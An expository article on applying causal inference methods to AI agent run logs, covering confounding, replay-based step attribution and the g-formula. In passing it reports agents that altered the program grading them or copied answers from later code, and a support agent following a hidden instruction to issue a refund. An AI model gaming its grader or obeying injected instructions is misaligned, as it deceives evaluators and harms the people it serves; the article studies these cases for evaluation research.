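# Econometric causal inference and the question of which agent behaviours cause success or failure

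## What a causal claim about an agent's behaviour requires

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, such as what a drug does to patients or what a training course does to wages. Its most trusted method is the randomised experiment. Economists and epidemiologists often have to work without one, using medical records and surveys in which people received a treatment for their own reasons. Over half a century, they have developed methods for such data and a fairly clear account of when those methods fail.

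AI agents now produce the same kind of data. An agent is a language model that works on a task by acting repeatedly on a computer or a website, leaving a step-by-step record. Researchers and companies read these records to learn which habits make agents succeed and which lead to harm. Those are causal questions, but in most records nobody randomised the habits.

### Inside a run

A run (many papers say "trajectory" or "trace") is one attempt by an agent at one task. It begins with instructions and proceeds in steps. At each step the model writes text, usually reasoning followed by a command or a call to a tool such as a file editor. The computer carries out the command and adds the result to what the model reads before its next step. The run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or cost. A grader, often a set of software tests, then marks the run as a success or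 failure.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes two runs on the same bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. A function for displaying decimal numbers was losing precision, and the fix takes one line. Both agents used the same scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and prompts. The agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and succeeded in 37 actions. The agent built on the older GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed after 36 actions.

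The checking may explain why those two runs ended differently. But the runs also used different models, and Claude 4 Sonnet might have repaired that line without any checking.

Reading more runs shows how much agents' habits vary, but it does not remove this doubt. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, used a rule-based program to sort the actions in 143,209 runs into classes such as searching, editing and testing. They then compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and solved almost the same share of tasks. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of working style. Researchers call a class of this sort, such as "runs the tests before editing", a behaviour, and many different texts can count as the same behaviour.

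Developers search the logs for behaviours worth encouraging. For instance, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) counts sequences of four actions and looks for those more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Safety evaluators look for conduct that a passing score doesn't reveal. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects documented cases of agents that found the answer in a later version of the code they were meant to fix, agents that altered the program grading them, and customer-service agents that got refunds or charges wrong by more than double the correct amount.

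An evaluator may need only a few confirmed cases of a harmful act, but needs stronger evidence to claim that a behaviour raises or lowers the chance of success. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical controls for such claims, and even then they advise against causal language unless the study has an experimental or "pseudo-experimental" design.

### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Suppose the behaviour is running the project's tests before making the first edit. For any run, let Y(1) be the outcome if the agent tests first and Y(0) the outcome if it does not, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Statisticians call these the potential outcomes. The effect of testing first on that run is Y(1) − Y(0), which no log contains because only one of the two outcomes is observed for each run.

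Averages are more tractable. The average treatment effect is

ATE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over all the runs in question. In words, it is the share of runs that would succeed if every run tested first, minus the share that would succeed if none did.

A habit that makes some runs succeed and as many others fail would have an average effect of zero. Hernán and Robins (2020) give a similar example in *Causal Inference*, the standard textbook in epidemiology, where each member of a family of twenty Greek gods may receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all of them had the transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero, yet the operation would kill six of them and save another six.

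Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) therefore defines the target for a task x and an agent configuration a as the expected outcome over repeated runs, μ_a(x), and the effect as the difference between two configurations' expected outcomes, averaged over tasks. An evaluator can run the same task many times under each configuration, which a doctor cannot do with a patient.

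Most logs do not come from such an arrangement. The agent chose whether to test first, and the analyst has to reconstruct why. Zhang discusses a similar case, in which agents can look up a stored procedure, or "skill", when they judge it useful. In an experiment by Cho and Park, runs in which the agent looked up a skill did better than runs in which it did not. But on the tasks where look-ups occurred, the agent did worse than it did with the skills switched off. In the first comparison, the agent's own choices determined the two groups, and part of the gap between them comes from differences in task difficulty. The second comparison is better matched, but it still selects tasks by what happened during the run, so Zhang does not accept it as the effect of a look-up either.

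### A worked example with 1,000 runs

The distortion can be large. Suppose a company has logged 1,000 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones.

| Tasks | Runs that tested first | Successes | Runs that did not | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 85 (85%) |
| Hard | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 140 (35%) |
| All | 500 | 400 (80%) | 500 | 225 (45%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of 35 percentage points in favour of testing first, but the gap is 5 points among easy tasks and 5 points among hard tasks.

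The other 30 points come from the mix of tasks. Easy tasks made up 80% of the runs that tested first but only 20% of the rest, a difference of 60 points. An easy task raises the success rate by 50 points whether or not the agent tests first, and 60% of 50 is 30. Task difficulty is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the behaviour and the outcome.

To get a single figure for all 1,000 runs, epidemiologists use a method called standardisation. It takes the success rate at each level of difficulty and weights it by the share of all runs at that level:

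- if every run tested first: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%
- if no run did: 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 35% = 60%

The difference is 5 points, which is the average treatment effect if difficulty is the only confounder. The company's agents now succeed on 62.5% of runs. On these numbers, ordering them all to test first would raise that to 65%, not the 80% a manager might expect from the bottom row.

### The three assumptions

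Going from 35 points to 5 took only arithmetic, but calling the 5 points an effect requires three assumptions, which Hernán and Robins concede are "often heroic" in unrandomised data.

Consistency: a run in which the agent did test first ended as it would have ended had someone made the agent test first.

No unmeasured confounding (also called exchangeability) means that, among runs on equally difficult tasks, those that tested first and those that did not would have succeeded as often as each other if every run had tested first, and likewise if none had.

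Positivity, also called overlap, means that on both easy and hard tasks, the agent had some chance of testing first and some chance of not doing so.

Each assumption justifies one step in the calculation. Write A for the behaviour and L for difficulty. The goal is to estimate E[Y(1)], which is the average of E[Y(1) | L] over the two levels of difficulty. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding lets the analyst replace E[Y(1) | L] with E[Y(1) | A = 1, L], the average among runs that did test first. Consistency then lets the analyst replace the potential outcome Y(1) with the recorded outcome Y. Positivity guarantees that such runs exist at both levels of difficulty. The same three steps give E[Y(0)].

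Consistency is trivially true for a treatment with a single version, but "testing first" has many. An agent might run the whole test suite, the one test that exposes the bug, or a file of tests unrelated to the task. If these have different effects, Y(1) has no definite value until we specify which version we mean. Hernán and Robins give the example of a man who gains 20 kilograms. He might have a fatal heart attack if he gained the weight by giving up exercise, but not if he gained it by eating more, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" is too vague to estimate. They recommend specifying the intervention until experts agree that the remaining variation does not affect the outcome, which is hard to do for behaviours that consist of text.

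Most disputes over log studies are about exchangeability, because no test on the log can confirm it. Suppose the 1,000 runs came from two models, a strong one and a weak one, but the log did not record which model produced each run. At each level of difficulty, the strong model produced three quarters of the runs that tested first and half of the others. The strong model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, the weak model succeeds on 75% and 25%, and testing first makes no difference to either. The easy runs that tested first then succeed at a rate of ¾ × 95% + ¼ × 75% = 90%, and the other easy runs succeed at a rate of ½ × 95% + ½ × 75% = 85%. For hard tasks, the same calculation gives 40% and 35%. Every number in the table is the same as before, but the true effect of testing first is zero.

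So the table is equally consistent with an effect of 5 points and with no effect. A million more runs of the same kind would not help to choose between them. That requires knowing how the runs came about, which in this case one extra column in the log would record.

Violations of positivity, by contrast, can show up in the data. The condition easily holds in the example, because agents tested first on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If they had tested first on all 500 easy tasks, the top row would have no success rate for agents that didn't test first, so there would be nothing to subtract from the 90%. We then couldn't estimate the average effect over all tasks without a further assumption. Positivity is easy to meet with two levels of difficulty and a yes-or-no behaviour, but much harder when the circumstances are a long history of text and the behaviour is one particular sentence.

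### A reversal in real logs

Research on the length of runs provides a real example close to the invented one. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents and concluded that longer, more variable runs often signal failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção checked this on 9,374 runs, in which 19 agents each attempted the same 500 tasks. When they looked at each agent separately, failed runs were longer than successful ones for every agent, by 14% to 112%.

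They then compared successful and failed runs within each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. This time the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed ones. The result probably reversed because every agent took more steps on harder tasks, which are also the tasks where agents fail more often.

Fixing the task means comparing different agents, and the agents that solve more tasks may also work longer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that long runs cause success. Mehtiyev and Assunção note that each comparison removes one confounder and leaves the other in place. Consistency is also a problem, because a run gets longer both when the agent checks its work twice and when its search tool breaks, and there is no reason to expect these to have the same effect. Body weight poses the same problem, since it too can change in ways that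 have different effects.

Holding both the agent and the task fixed requires several runs of each combination. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses 515 combinations of model and task in which some runs succeeded and others failed, and argues that keeping to the tools typical of successful runs on a task causes success. This comparison is far better than pooling all runs, because neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain a difference within a combination. The causal claim still requires what the paper calls a "standard exogeneity assumption", which means that whatever pushed a run away from the usual tools must not also have harmed it in some other way. For example, a tool that times out early in a run could easily do both.

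### Where the methods come from

The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the notation of potential outcomes for unrandomised data. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974), he concluded that researchers should randomise whenever possible, but that carefully controlled unrandomised data are a reasonable and often necessary substitute. In the 1980s the epidemiologist James Robins extended the framework to treatments that doctors revise as a patient's condition changes. These revisions are the closest medical analogue to an agent choosing its next step.

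Economists encountered the problem while studying the labour market. In the 1970s, James Heckman worked out how to correct for self-selected samples, such as surveys that record wages only for people who have jobs. In 1986, Robert LaLonde tested economists' standard corrections using a job-training programme that had assigned its places at random. He replaced the programme's control group with people drawn from national surveys and found that the corrections often failed to recover the experimental result.

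*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying this toolkit to language models in general. It goes through the stages of building a model, from choosing training data to final evaluation, and recasts the decisions at each stage as treatments with potential outcomes. One of its examples is a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model will look worse in the logs than it is. This is the same confounding by difficulty as in the 1,000 runs, but here it biases the comparison against the treatment.

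Frauen and colleagues are more cautious about agents. A router makes one choice per query, while an agent makes a long series of choices, each of which changes what it sees next. They say an adequate method would have to handle tool results that lie on the path between an action and the outcome, confounders that change during a run, alternatives that rarely appear in the logs, and the resources needed to run a whole task for a single outcome. They leave the causal evaluation of agent behaviour as an open problem.

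## Which effect of a step is being estimated

An agent makes many choices in a row, so "this step caused the failure" can refer to several different effects. The sizes of these effects can differ widely, even for the same step of the same run.

Consider an invented agent that has to fix one particular bug. It has an even chance of opening the right file or the wrong one. It then either runs the project's tests before editing or edits straight away, and it does each half the time. Its chance of success depends on both:

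| | Tests first | Edits straight away |
|---|---|---|
| Right file | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong file | 50% | 10% |

Suppose an agent opened the wrong file, started editing straight away without running the tests, and failed. Someone trying to explain that run would want to know how much skipping the tests contributed to the failure.

### Four answers about one step

The company with 1,000 logged runs could cite its estimate that testing first has an average effect of 5 percentage points. That estimate helps to judge the habit in general, but this bug may be very different from the average task.

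Another answer keeps the history of the run and swaps a single action. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, write this effect as

E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | history],

where a is the action the agent took, a′ is the alternative, and the history is everything in the run before that step. The agent had already opened the wrong file, so the effect of swapping is 50% − 10% = 40 points. He and colleagues prove that logs can reveal this quantity under certain conditions, one being that they contain everything the model read.

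A developer might instead restart the agent from the beginning with an instruction to test first. Half of the new runs would open the right file, so 70% would succeed, compared with 40% if the agent restarted and never tested. The effect of restarting with the change is therefore 30 points, which is smaller than 40 points because half of the new runs never make the mistake that made testing valuable. An instruction at the start could also change how the agent searches, and the estimate would include the effect of that change too. According to He and colleagues, most studies that alter one part of an agent restart it this way, yet describe the result as if they had changed one step of the original run.

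Someone investigating the incident may want to know whether testing would have avoided this particular failure. Statisticians call the answer the probability of necessity:

P(Y(a′) = 1 | history, the agent chose a, Y = 0).

Starting from the wrong file, 50% of runs succeed with testing and 10% succeed without it. We can't observe the same run both with and without testing, so we don't know how many runs would succeed either way. Out of every 100 runs, 90 would fail without testing. If every run that succeeds without testing would also succeed with it, testing turns 40 of those 90 failures into successes, or 44%. If none of them would, testing turns 50 of the 90 into successes, or 56%. More replays would not narrow that range, because narrowing it requires an assumption about how luck in one version of a run carries over to the other.

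He and colleagues make such an assumption for the altered step. They represent each choice as the model's preferences plus random noise, and keep the noise the same when they change the action. They still average over the randomness in later steps, so they don't claim to recover exactly what would have happened.

The useful effect to estimate depends on the decision. A developer choosing a default instruction needs the effect of a restart. Deciding whether a monitor should interrupt a run requires the effect of swapping the next action, given what the agent has already done.

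Keeping the history fixed is also complicated, because a run leaves traces both in the text that the model reads and in the files on the computer. Suppose an agent corrupts a file at step 5. An evaluator deletes the mistake from the text and replays the run from step 10, but leaves the file damaged. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) explains that this replay measures only the effect of showing the mistake to the agent, given the damage. Epidemiologists call that a controlled direct effect. To measure the total effect, the evaluator has to replay the run from before step 5 or repair both the text and the file.

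The state of the files can greatly affect whether an agent succeeds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state, but 36.5% when they worked on the code as earlier fixes had left it.

### Dividing the outcome among the steps

He and colleagues also show how to spread an outcome over a whole run. Let v_t be the expected outcome given everything up to and including step t:

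v_t = E[Y | history to t].

An evaluator can estimate v_t by restarting the agent many times from that point and counting the successes. In the bug example, all four cells of the table are equally likely at the start, so v_0 is their average, 55%. Opening the wrong file lowers the value to 30%, editing straight away lowers it to 10%, and the eventual failure lowers it to 0. These changes of −25, −20 and −10 points add up to −55, which is Y − v_0.

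The increment at step t is Δ_t = v_t − v_(t−1). The increments always sum to v_T − v_0, because every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. No uncertainty remains at the end of the run, so v_T is the outcome itself.

Each increment splits further into an action part and an observation part, where a_t is the action and o_t is what the computer returned:

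- action part: E[Y | history, a_t] − E[Y | history]
- observation part: E[Y | history, a_t, o_t] − E[Y | history, a_t]

In a second hypothetical run, the agent opened the wrong file but did run the tests. Choosing to run them raised its chance of success from 30% to 50%, so the action part is +20 points. The tests then passed, misleadingly, and the chance fell to 20%, so the observation part is −30 and the whole increment is −10. An analyst who looked only at the total would discourage a good decision. As He and colleagues note, the two parts call for different remedies, better planning for the action part and better tools for the observation part.

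The action part compares a step with what this agent usually does. In the failed run, editing straight away lowered v by 20 points, although testing instead would have left v 40 points higher than editing did. The measured drop is smaller because the agent tests half the time, and the baseline already reflects that. If it never tested after opening the wrong file, v would already be 10% before the step, and skipping the tests would score zero. An agent's worst habits can therefore have an increment of zero if it never departs from them.

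The step effects also add up exactly only when the true values are used. With eight replays at each of 190 points, He and colleagues found no step effect that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

Still, under this definition a step can matter even when no later step uses its output. Some analysts treat such steps as irrelevant, but He and colleagues point out that a search with no results gives later steps nothing to use and may still lead the agent to abandon the right directory. Opening a long file, by contrast, can add thousands of words to the history without changing what the agent does next.

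### When one label covers many actions

All of these quantities depend on consistency, which is questionable for "testing first". "Expressing doubt" is even less well defined, because an agent might write that it is unsure just before checking its work or just before giving up.

The example of the man who gained 20 kilograms reflects a real dispute among epidemiologists. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) raised the same objection to the many studies that had estimated a strong effect of obesity on mortality, and added that the vagueness also undermines the other two assumptions, exchangeability and positivity. This applies to agents too. An agent's reasons for running one test may differ from its reasons for running the whole suite, so "testing" has no single list of confounders to adjust for.

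One response is to accept the mixture and say what it contains. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) considers patients who can choose surgery but not their surgeon. The relevant effect for them is that of surgery averaged over the surgeons they might get. Formally, the potential outcome Y(a) becomes Y(a, K(a)), where K(a) is the version of treatment a that the person would have received.

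The average effect of a step depends on how often the agent uses each version of it. Suppose that running the one test that exposes the bug adds 12 points, running the whole suite adds 4, and running unrelated tests subtracts 4. An agent that uses these versions 50%, 25% and 25% of the time gains 6 points on average from testing. An agent that uses them 25%, 25% and 50% of the time gains 2. Both figures are correct, but a developer who used the first agent's logs to predict the second agent's gain would overestimate it.

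Some epidemiologists think the demand for well-defined interventions goes too far. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce argue in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) that it would stop researchers from treating states such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes, although epidemiology has long done so successfully. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal diagrams, argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can manipulate them.

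That may be right as philosophy, but it does not help a developer predict which of the two figures to expect. Yanovski and colleagues, quoted in the review *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, make a more practical suggestion. Researchers could randomly assign people to several interventions that reduce weight in different ways. If health improved by similar amounts, there would be some reason to attribute the improvement to the weight loss itself. This is fairly easy to do with agents, because a developer can ask for tests in the prompt, have the scaffold run them automatically, or insert the command at a chosen step. If the effects are similar, "testing" is a good enough label for all three.

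Social scientists who study the effects of text face a further difficulty, because nobody can directly observe the property they care about. A property such as politeness is a latent treatment, which a reader or a classifier has to infer from the words. Fong and Grimmer (2016) studied how political candidates should describe their personal history to appeal to voters, and Egami and colleagues (2018) studied how consumers should word complaints to get faster responses.

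Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, define the effect of politeness by imagining that someone tells the writer to be polite. But the outcome comes from a reader, who perceives the politeness along with the text's other properties, such as topic and length. They prove that, under three conditions, the effect of the writer's intent equals the effect of the reader's perception, and both can be identified from data. The text must account for any confounding between the reader's perception and the outcome. Readers must perceive the intent correctly. Whatever the text's other properties, the probability that a reader finds it polite must be strictly between zero and one.

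At each step of an agent's run, the model reads what it wrote earlier, and the effect of that text depends on where it appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which identical wrong claims appeared either as the model's own thoughts or as messages from a user, a tool or a memory store. Changing the apparent source changed how often models explicitly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. Showing an agent a false claim is therefore at least two different treatments, depending on whether the claim appears to be the model's own.

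Classifiers also mislabel text. Pryzant and colleagues show that, after proper adjustment for the rest of the text, such errors shrink the estimated effect. If 10% of the passages labelled "doubt" contain none, 10% of the other passages do contain it, and the true effect is 20 points in every text, the estimate is 20 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 16. In their simulations with Amazon reviews, estimates could become unreliable when labels were less than 80% accurate. The result that errors shrink an effect without reversing it holds only if the effect has the same sign in every text. Doubt fails this condition if it sometimes leads the agent to check and sometimes to give up.

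### What replay scores measure

Several tools now score steps by replaying failed runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. To score a step, Shah's tool keeps every earlier step, draws that step again from the same model, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times.

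Suppose the model decides on a refund in 60% of the runs where it reads this message. Redrawing the decision then cuts the rate of wrongful refunds from 100% to 60%. Redrawing the harmless look-up also cuts it to 60%, because the agent then makes its decision again. Redrawing the refund command after the decision leaves the rate at 100%.

Shah therefore looks for the "point of commitment", the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This rule correctly picks out the decision, but it works less well when the outcome stays uncertain for longer. In terms of the value function, the score for step t is v_(t−1) − Y, everything the run lost from that step onwards. In the bug example, redrawing the search rescues 55% of runs, redrawing the choice to skip the tests rescues 30%, and redrawing the step after that still rescues 10%. With a few replays, an evaluator might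 be unable to tell 10% from zero, and the rule would select the skipped tests. With 1,000 replays it would select a later step, so the step identified as the "cause" would depend on the number of replays.

Other researchers look for the earliest step. Who&When, a widely used benchmark for locating agents' errors, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success, and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the task as finding the earliest step responsible. This convention points towards the first mistake, while the other points towards the last chance to recover. Both are useful to know, but a tool built to find one will look inaccurate if someone grades it against labels for the other.

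*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more generous rule. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes K corrected versions. The tool then reruns the later steps or, where it cannot, uses a model to predict the outcome. The step scores 1 if any of the K versions makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise.

Taking the best of several attempts rewards luck. Suppose a step is irrelevant, but rerunning everything after it has a 20% chance of success anyway. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

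1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

With three attempts, the number in the main experiments, it is 49%. In a long run, many irrelevant steps would score 1.

The proposed corrections may also draw on the correct answer, because the prompt that requests them includes it, with an instruction not to use it directly. A replacement step that contains the solution can make a failed run succeed whether or not the original step caused the failure. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer from the prompt, the share of successful replacements fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions, but did not fall on grade-school mathematics or short programming problems.

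Figures from Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that the score is not very selective. They say that in most repaired runs only one or two steps score 1. But in a separate test on 100 failed mathematics runs, with K = 5 and a model predicting the outcomes, 615 of 825 steps, or about six per run, had at least two successful replacements. Their precision measure can't show whether the score is selective, because it counts a flagged step as correct if some replacement rescued the run, and that is the same criterion used to flag the step.

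A better score would compare the agent's success rate with the replacement step to its success rate with the original step, rerunning the later steps from the same point in both cases. For an irrelevant step, both rates would be 20% and the difference would be zero. The difference is the effect of swapping one action, given the history.

### Failures that need two bad steps

Scoring steps one at a time breaks down when a failure needs two of them. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records by mistake only if it selects the wrong account and also skips the confirmation. Each error happens 30% of the time, independently, and in this run both happened. If the agent made both choices again, the chance of failure would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so there are 91 points to explain. Four methods divide them differently:

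| Method | Wrong account | Skipped confirmation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw one step, keep the other | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Redraw one step and all later ones | 91 | 70 | 161 |
| Value increments (points lost) | 21 | 70 | 91 |
| Shapley values | 45.5 | 45.5 | 91 |

The first two methods count the same failure twice. The increments add up correctly but assign most of the failure to the later step, because the run was still likely to succeed after the first error. Shah's point of commitment would select only the skipped confirmation.

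Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, remove the dependence on order by averaging each step's contribution over all possible orders. When both steps are free to vary, the chance of failure is 9%. Holding the account error in place raises it to 30%, adding 21 percentage points, and then also holding the skipped confirmation in place raises it to 100%, adding 70. In the opposite order, the skipped confirmation adds 21 points and the account error adds 70. Each step's Shapley value is therefore (21 + 70) / 2 = 45.5 points.

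Shah tested this on a synthetic model with the same structure and a third, irrelevant step. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two causes and about zero for the irrelevant step. The estimated total was 0.909, and the true value was 0.91. This confirms that the calculation works where the answer is known, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah validated the tool on only two synthetic models.

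Real runs are harder to analyse. The number of combinations doubles with every step, so Shah's tool has to sample them. Some combinations also keep a later action after redrawing the earlier ones, so the agent could end up editing a file it never opened. Splitting the credit equally is a poor guide to repairs, because correcting either error alone would have saved the customer's records. The developer should start with whichever is easier to fix.

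## How far an agent's recorded history removes confounding

The effect of swapping one action is the change in outcome when the run's history up to that action is held fixed. To estimate it from logs, an analyst has to know that nothing outside that history influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome. Epidemiologists rarely know this about doctors' treatment decisions. It is easier to establish for agents, because a model can respond only to its input, and a good log records all of that input.

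### Confounders that earlier treatment changes

Doctors adjust treatment as a patient's condition changes, and the treatment also changes the condition. HIV care is the standard example. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes how, before a policy change in 2016, doctors started antiretroviral drugs only once a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, fell below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, which influenced later treatment decisions. The count therefore confounds the effect of later treatment and is also a result of earlier treatment.

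Agents' runs have the same structure. An agent that sees a failing test may be more likely to run the tests again, and its own earlier edits partly determine which tests fail.

Ordinary regression gives biased estimates here even when the data contain every confounder. Hernán and Robins show this with an invented trial of 32,000 patients. A coin toss determines who gets treatment at the start. A month later, doctors treat 80% of the patients with low CD4 counts and 40% of those with high counts, again choosing at random within each group. Neither treatment has any effect on the final health score.

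| Treated at the start | CD4 count a month later | Patients | Average health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | 4,000 | 84 |
| No | Low | 12,000 | 52 |
| Yes | High | 8,000 | 76 |
| Yes | Low | 8,000 | 44 |

The table leaves out the second treatment because, within each row, patients who received it scored the same as those who did not.

Patients treated both times average 54.7 and patients never treated average 68, so a direct comparison makes the treatment appear to lower the average by 13.3 points. Much of that gap exists because doctors gave the second treatment more often to sicker patients. The usual remedy is to compare patients with the same CD4 count. The treatment is harmless, but it still appears to lower the average by eight points, both among patients with high counts (76 − 84 = −8) and among those with low counts (44 − 52 = −8).

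The error arises because the count depends on both the early treatment and unmeasured damage to the immune system. Early treatment lifted some badly damaged patients into the high-count group. Patients whose counts stayed low despite treatment had worse damage than those whose counts were low without it. So at either count level, the treated patients had more immune damage. A variable that two others influence is called a collider, and holding it fixed creates a misleading association between them.

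*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes a second problem, which appears when the treatment does work. If early treatment improves health by raising the count, comparing patients with equal counts removes that benefit from the estimate.

Robins published a solution in 1986, the g-formula. For two treatments, A₀ and A₁, with a measurement L₁ between them, it is

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σₗ P(L₁ = l | A₀ = a₀) × E[Y | A₀ = a₀, L₁ = l, A₁ = a₁].

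The formula averages over the counts that the first treatment produces, instead of holding the count fixed. Half of the patients treated at the start had high counts later, so always treating gives 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60. Only a quarter of those untreated at the start did, so never treating gives 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60. The difference is zero, which is correct. With more time points, the formula repeats the averaging at each one.

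The g-formula needs consistency and positivity at every time point, and it also needs sequential exchangeability:

A_t is independent of Y(g), given the history up to time t, for every treatment strategy g.

The assumption is that, among patients with the same record so far, the next treatment does not depend on how well they would do under any strategy. An experiment guarantees this if it assigns each treatment at random, with probabilities that depend only on the record. Hernán and Robins warn that nobody can be certain the assumption holds in ordinary medical data. A doctor may have based a treatment on something that was never recorded.

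### Why an agent's choice resembles a coin toss

He and colleagues argue that for agents this part is free. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

- The logged history determines the model's context, meaning everything the model reads before it acts.
- The noise that picks one action from the model's probabilities is independent of the task's difficulty, of the environment and of the noise at other steps.
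- The environment is replayable, so the same action under the same conditions returns the same result.

The proof has four steps. First, fix a history. The context is then fixed too, so the model gives each possible action a definite probability, and only the sampling noise remains to choose between them. Second, that noise has no connection with the task's difficulty or with anything that happens later, so neither does the action, once we know the history. Third, the outcome that would follow any given action depends only on the history, that action and later events. It is therefore independent of which action the agent actually took. Fourth, when the agent did take action a, the recorded outcome is the outcome under a. Together these give

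E[Y | history, do(a)] = E[Y | history, A_t = a],

for any action that had some chance of occurring. The left side is the average outcome if someone sets the action to a, and the right side is the average among logged runs in which the agent chose it.

Suppose an agent has read a vague bug report and two error messages. Given that text, it runs the tests 60% of the time and edits straight away 40% of the time. The task's difficulty helped produce the errors, but once the text is fixed, difficulty has no further effect on the choice, which depends only on a random draw. Runs that test from this point are therefore comparable to runs that edit from it, like the two arms of a randomised trial.

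Exchangeability follows here from how the system works, whereas no test on the 1,000 runs of the first example could confirm it. He and colleagues conclude that "the difficulty is inverted" compared with epidemiology: confounding is easy to rule out, but positivity can fail because at some steps the model practically always takes the same action.

The g-formula also extends from single actions to whole policies. As *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) explains, a new policy changes only the probabilities of the actions, while the environment responds to a given history and action as before. The probability of a run is then a product over its steps,

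π(a_t | history) × P(o_t | history, a_t),

where π is the policy and o_t is what the environment returns. Epidemiologists have to estimate the second factor with a statistical model, and *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* notes that this gets harder when several measurements change at once. No regression could predict pages of terminal output. But a developer can simply run the command and read the real output, so restarting an agent many times amounts to computing the g-formula by brute force.

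He and colleagues checked two of their assumptions on 499 tasks in which an agent built on GPT-5.5 had to find the files that needed changing. They repeated 100 actions three times each and got identical output every time, and the scaffold never shortened the context. They could not test the assumption about noise, which concerns the software that serves the model. Their setting was also easy because the agent could read files but not change them. An agent that installs packages and browses live websites is much harder to replay.

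### Where the log falls short of what the model read

When a run outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, many scaffolds compact the context by replacing its older parts with a summary. He et al. say that when compaction discards material, an unrecorded factor can influence both the action and the outcome, and no reweighting of the logs will recover the action's effect.

Compaction, which replaces an agent's old messages with a summary, introduces confounding only if the log lacks the text that the model read afterward. The old messages can no longer influence the next action directly, so the action is still random given the exact input. But if a scaffold saves the original messages and not the summary, two runs with identical logs might have had different summaries, one that named the faulty file and one that omitted it. The summary would affect both what the agent did next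 and whether it succeeded.

He and colleagues suggest an experiment that randomises when compaction happens, but they have not run it. Saving the full input to every model call is a simpler fix.

Some companies withhold part of that input by showing customers only a summary of the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This matters less if the scaffold deletes the reasoning after each step, because the reasoning can then affect the outcome only through the action it led to, which is in the log. Reasoning that stays in the context goes on influencing later steps.

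Suppose the hidden reasoning at one step includes the conclusion that the bug makes no sense. This may make the model more likely both to edit without testing at that step and to give up later. An analyst who sees only commands can't tell this run from one in which the model skipped the tests because it had found the cause. Replay can still give a valid comparison if the scaffold restores the hidden text with everything else, because the text is then part of the fixed history even though the analyst can't read it.

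An unrecorded fact about the computer, such as a corrupted file, may make a run fail, but it can influence the model's choice only through output that the model reads. It therefore does not confound that choice once the analysis controls for the recorded history, which includes that output, although it may change the size of the effect.

Confounding remains when analysts define a behaviour partly by how the computer responded. Mehtiyev and Assunção sort steps into 13 classes that combine the agent's action with the response. A clean edit and an edit that triggers a syntax error fall into different classes, as do a test run that passes and one that fails. These classes describe runs well, but a model can choose only to run a test. Whether the test passes depends partly on the state of the code, which also affects whether the run succeeds. "Had a passing test" is therefore confounded even given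 the full context. The same problem arises if a scaffold tries several edits and logs only the one that worked.

The log must also record the model and its settings, since leaving out the model column was enough to create a false effect in the first example.

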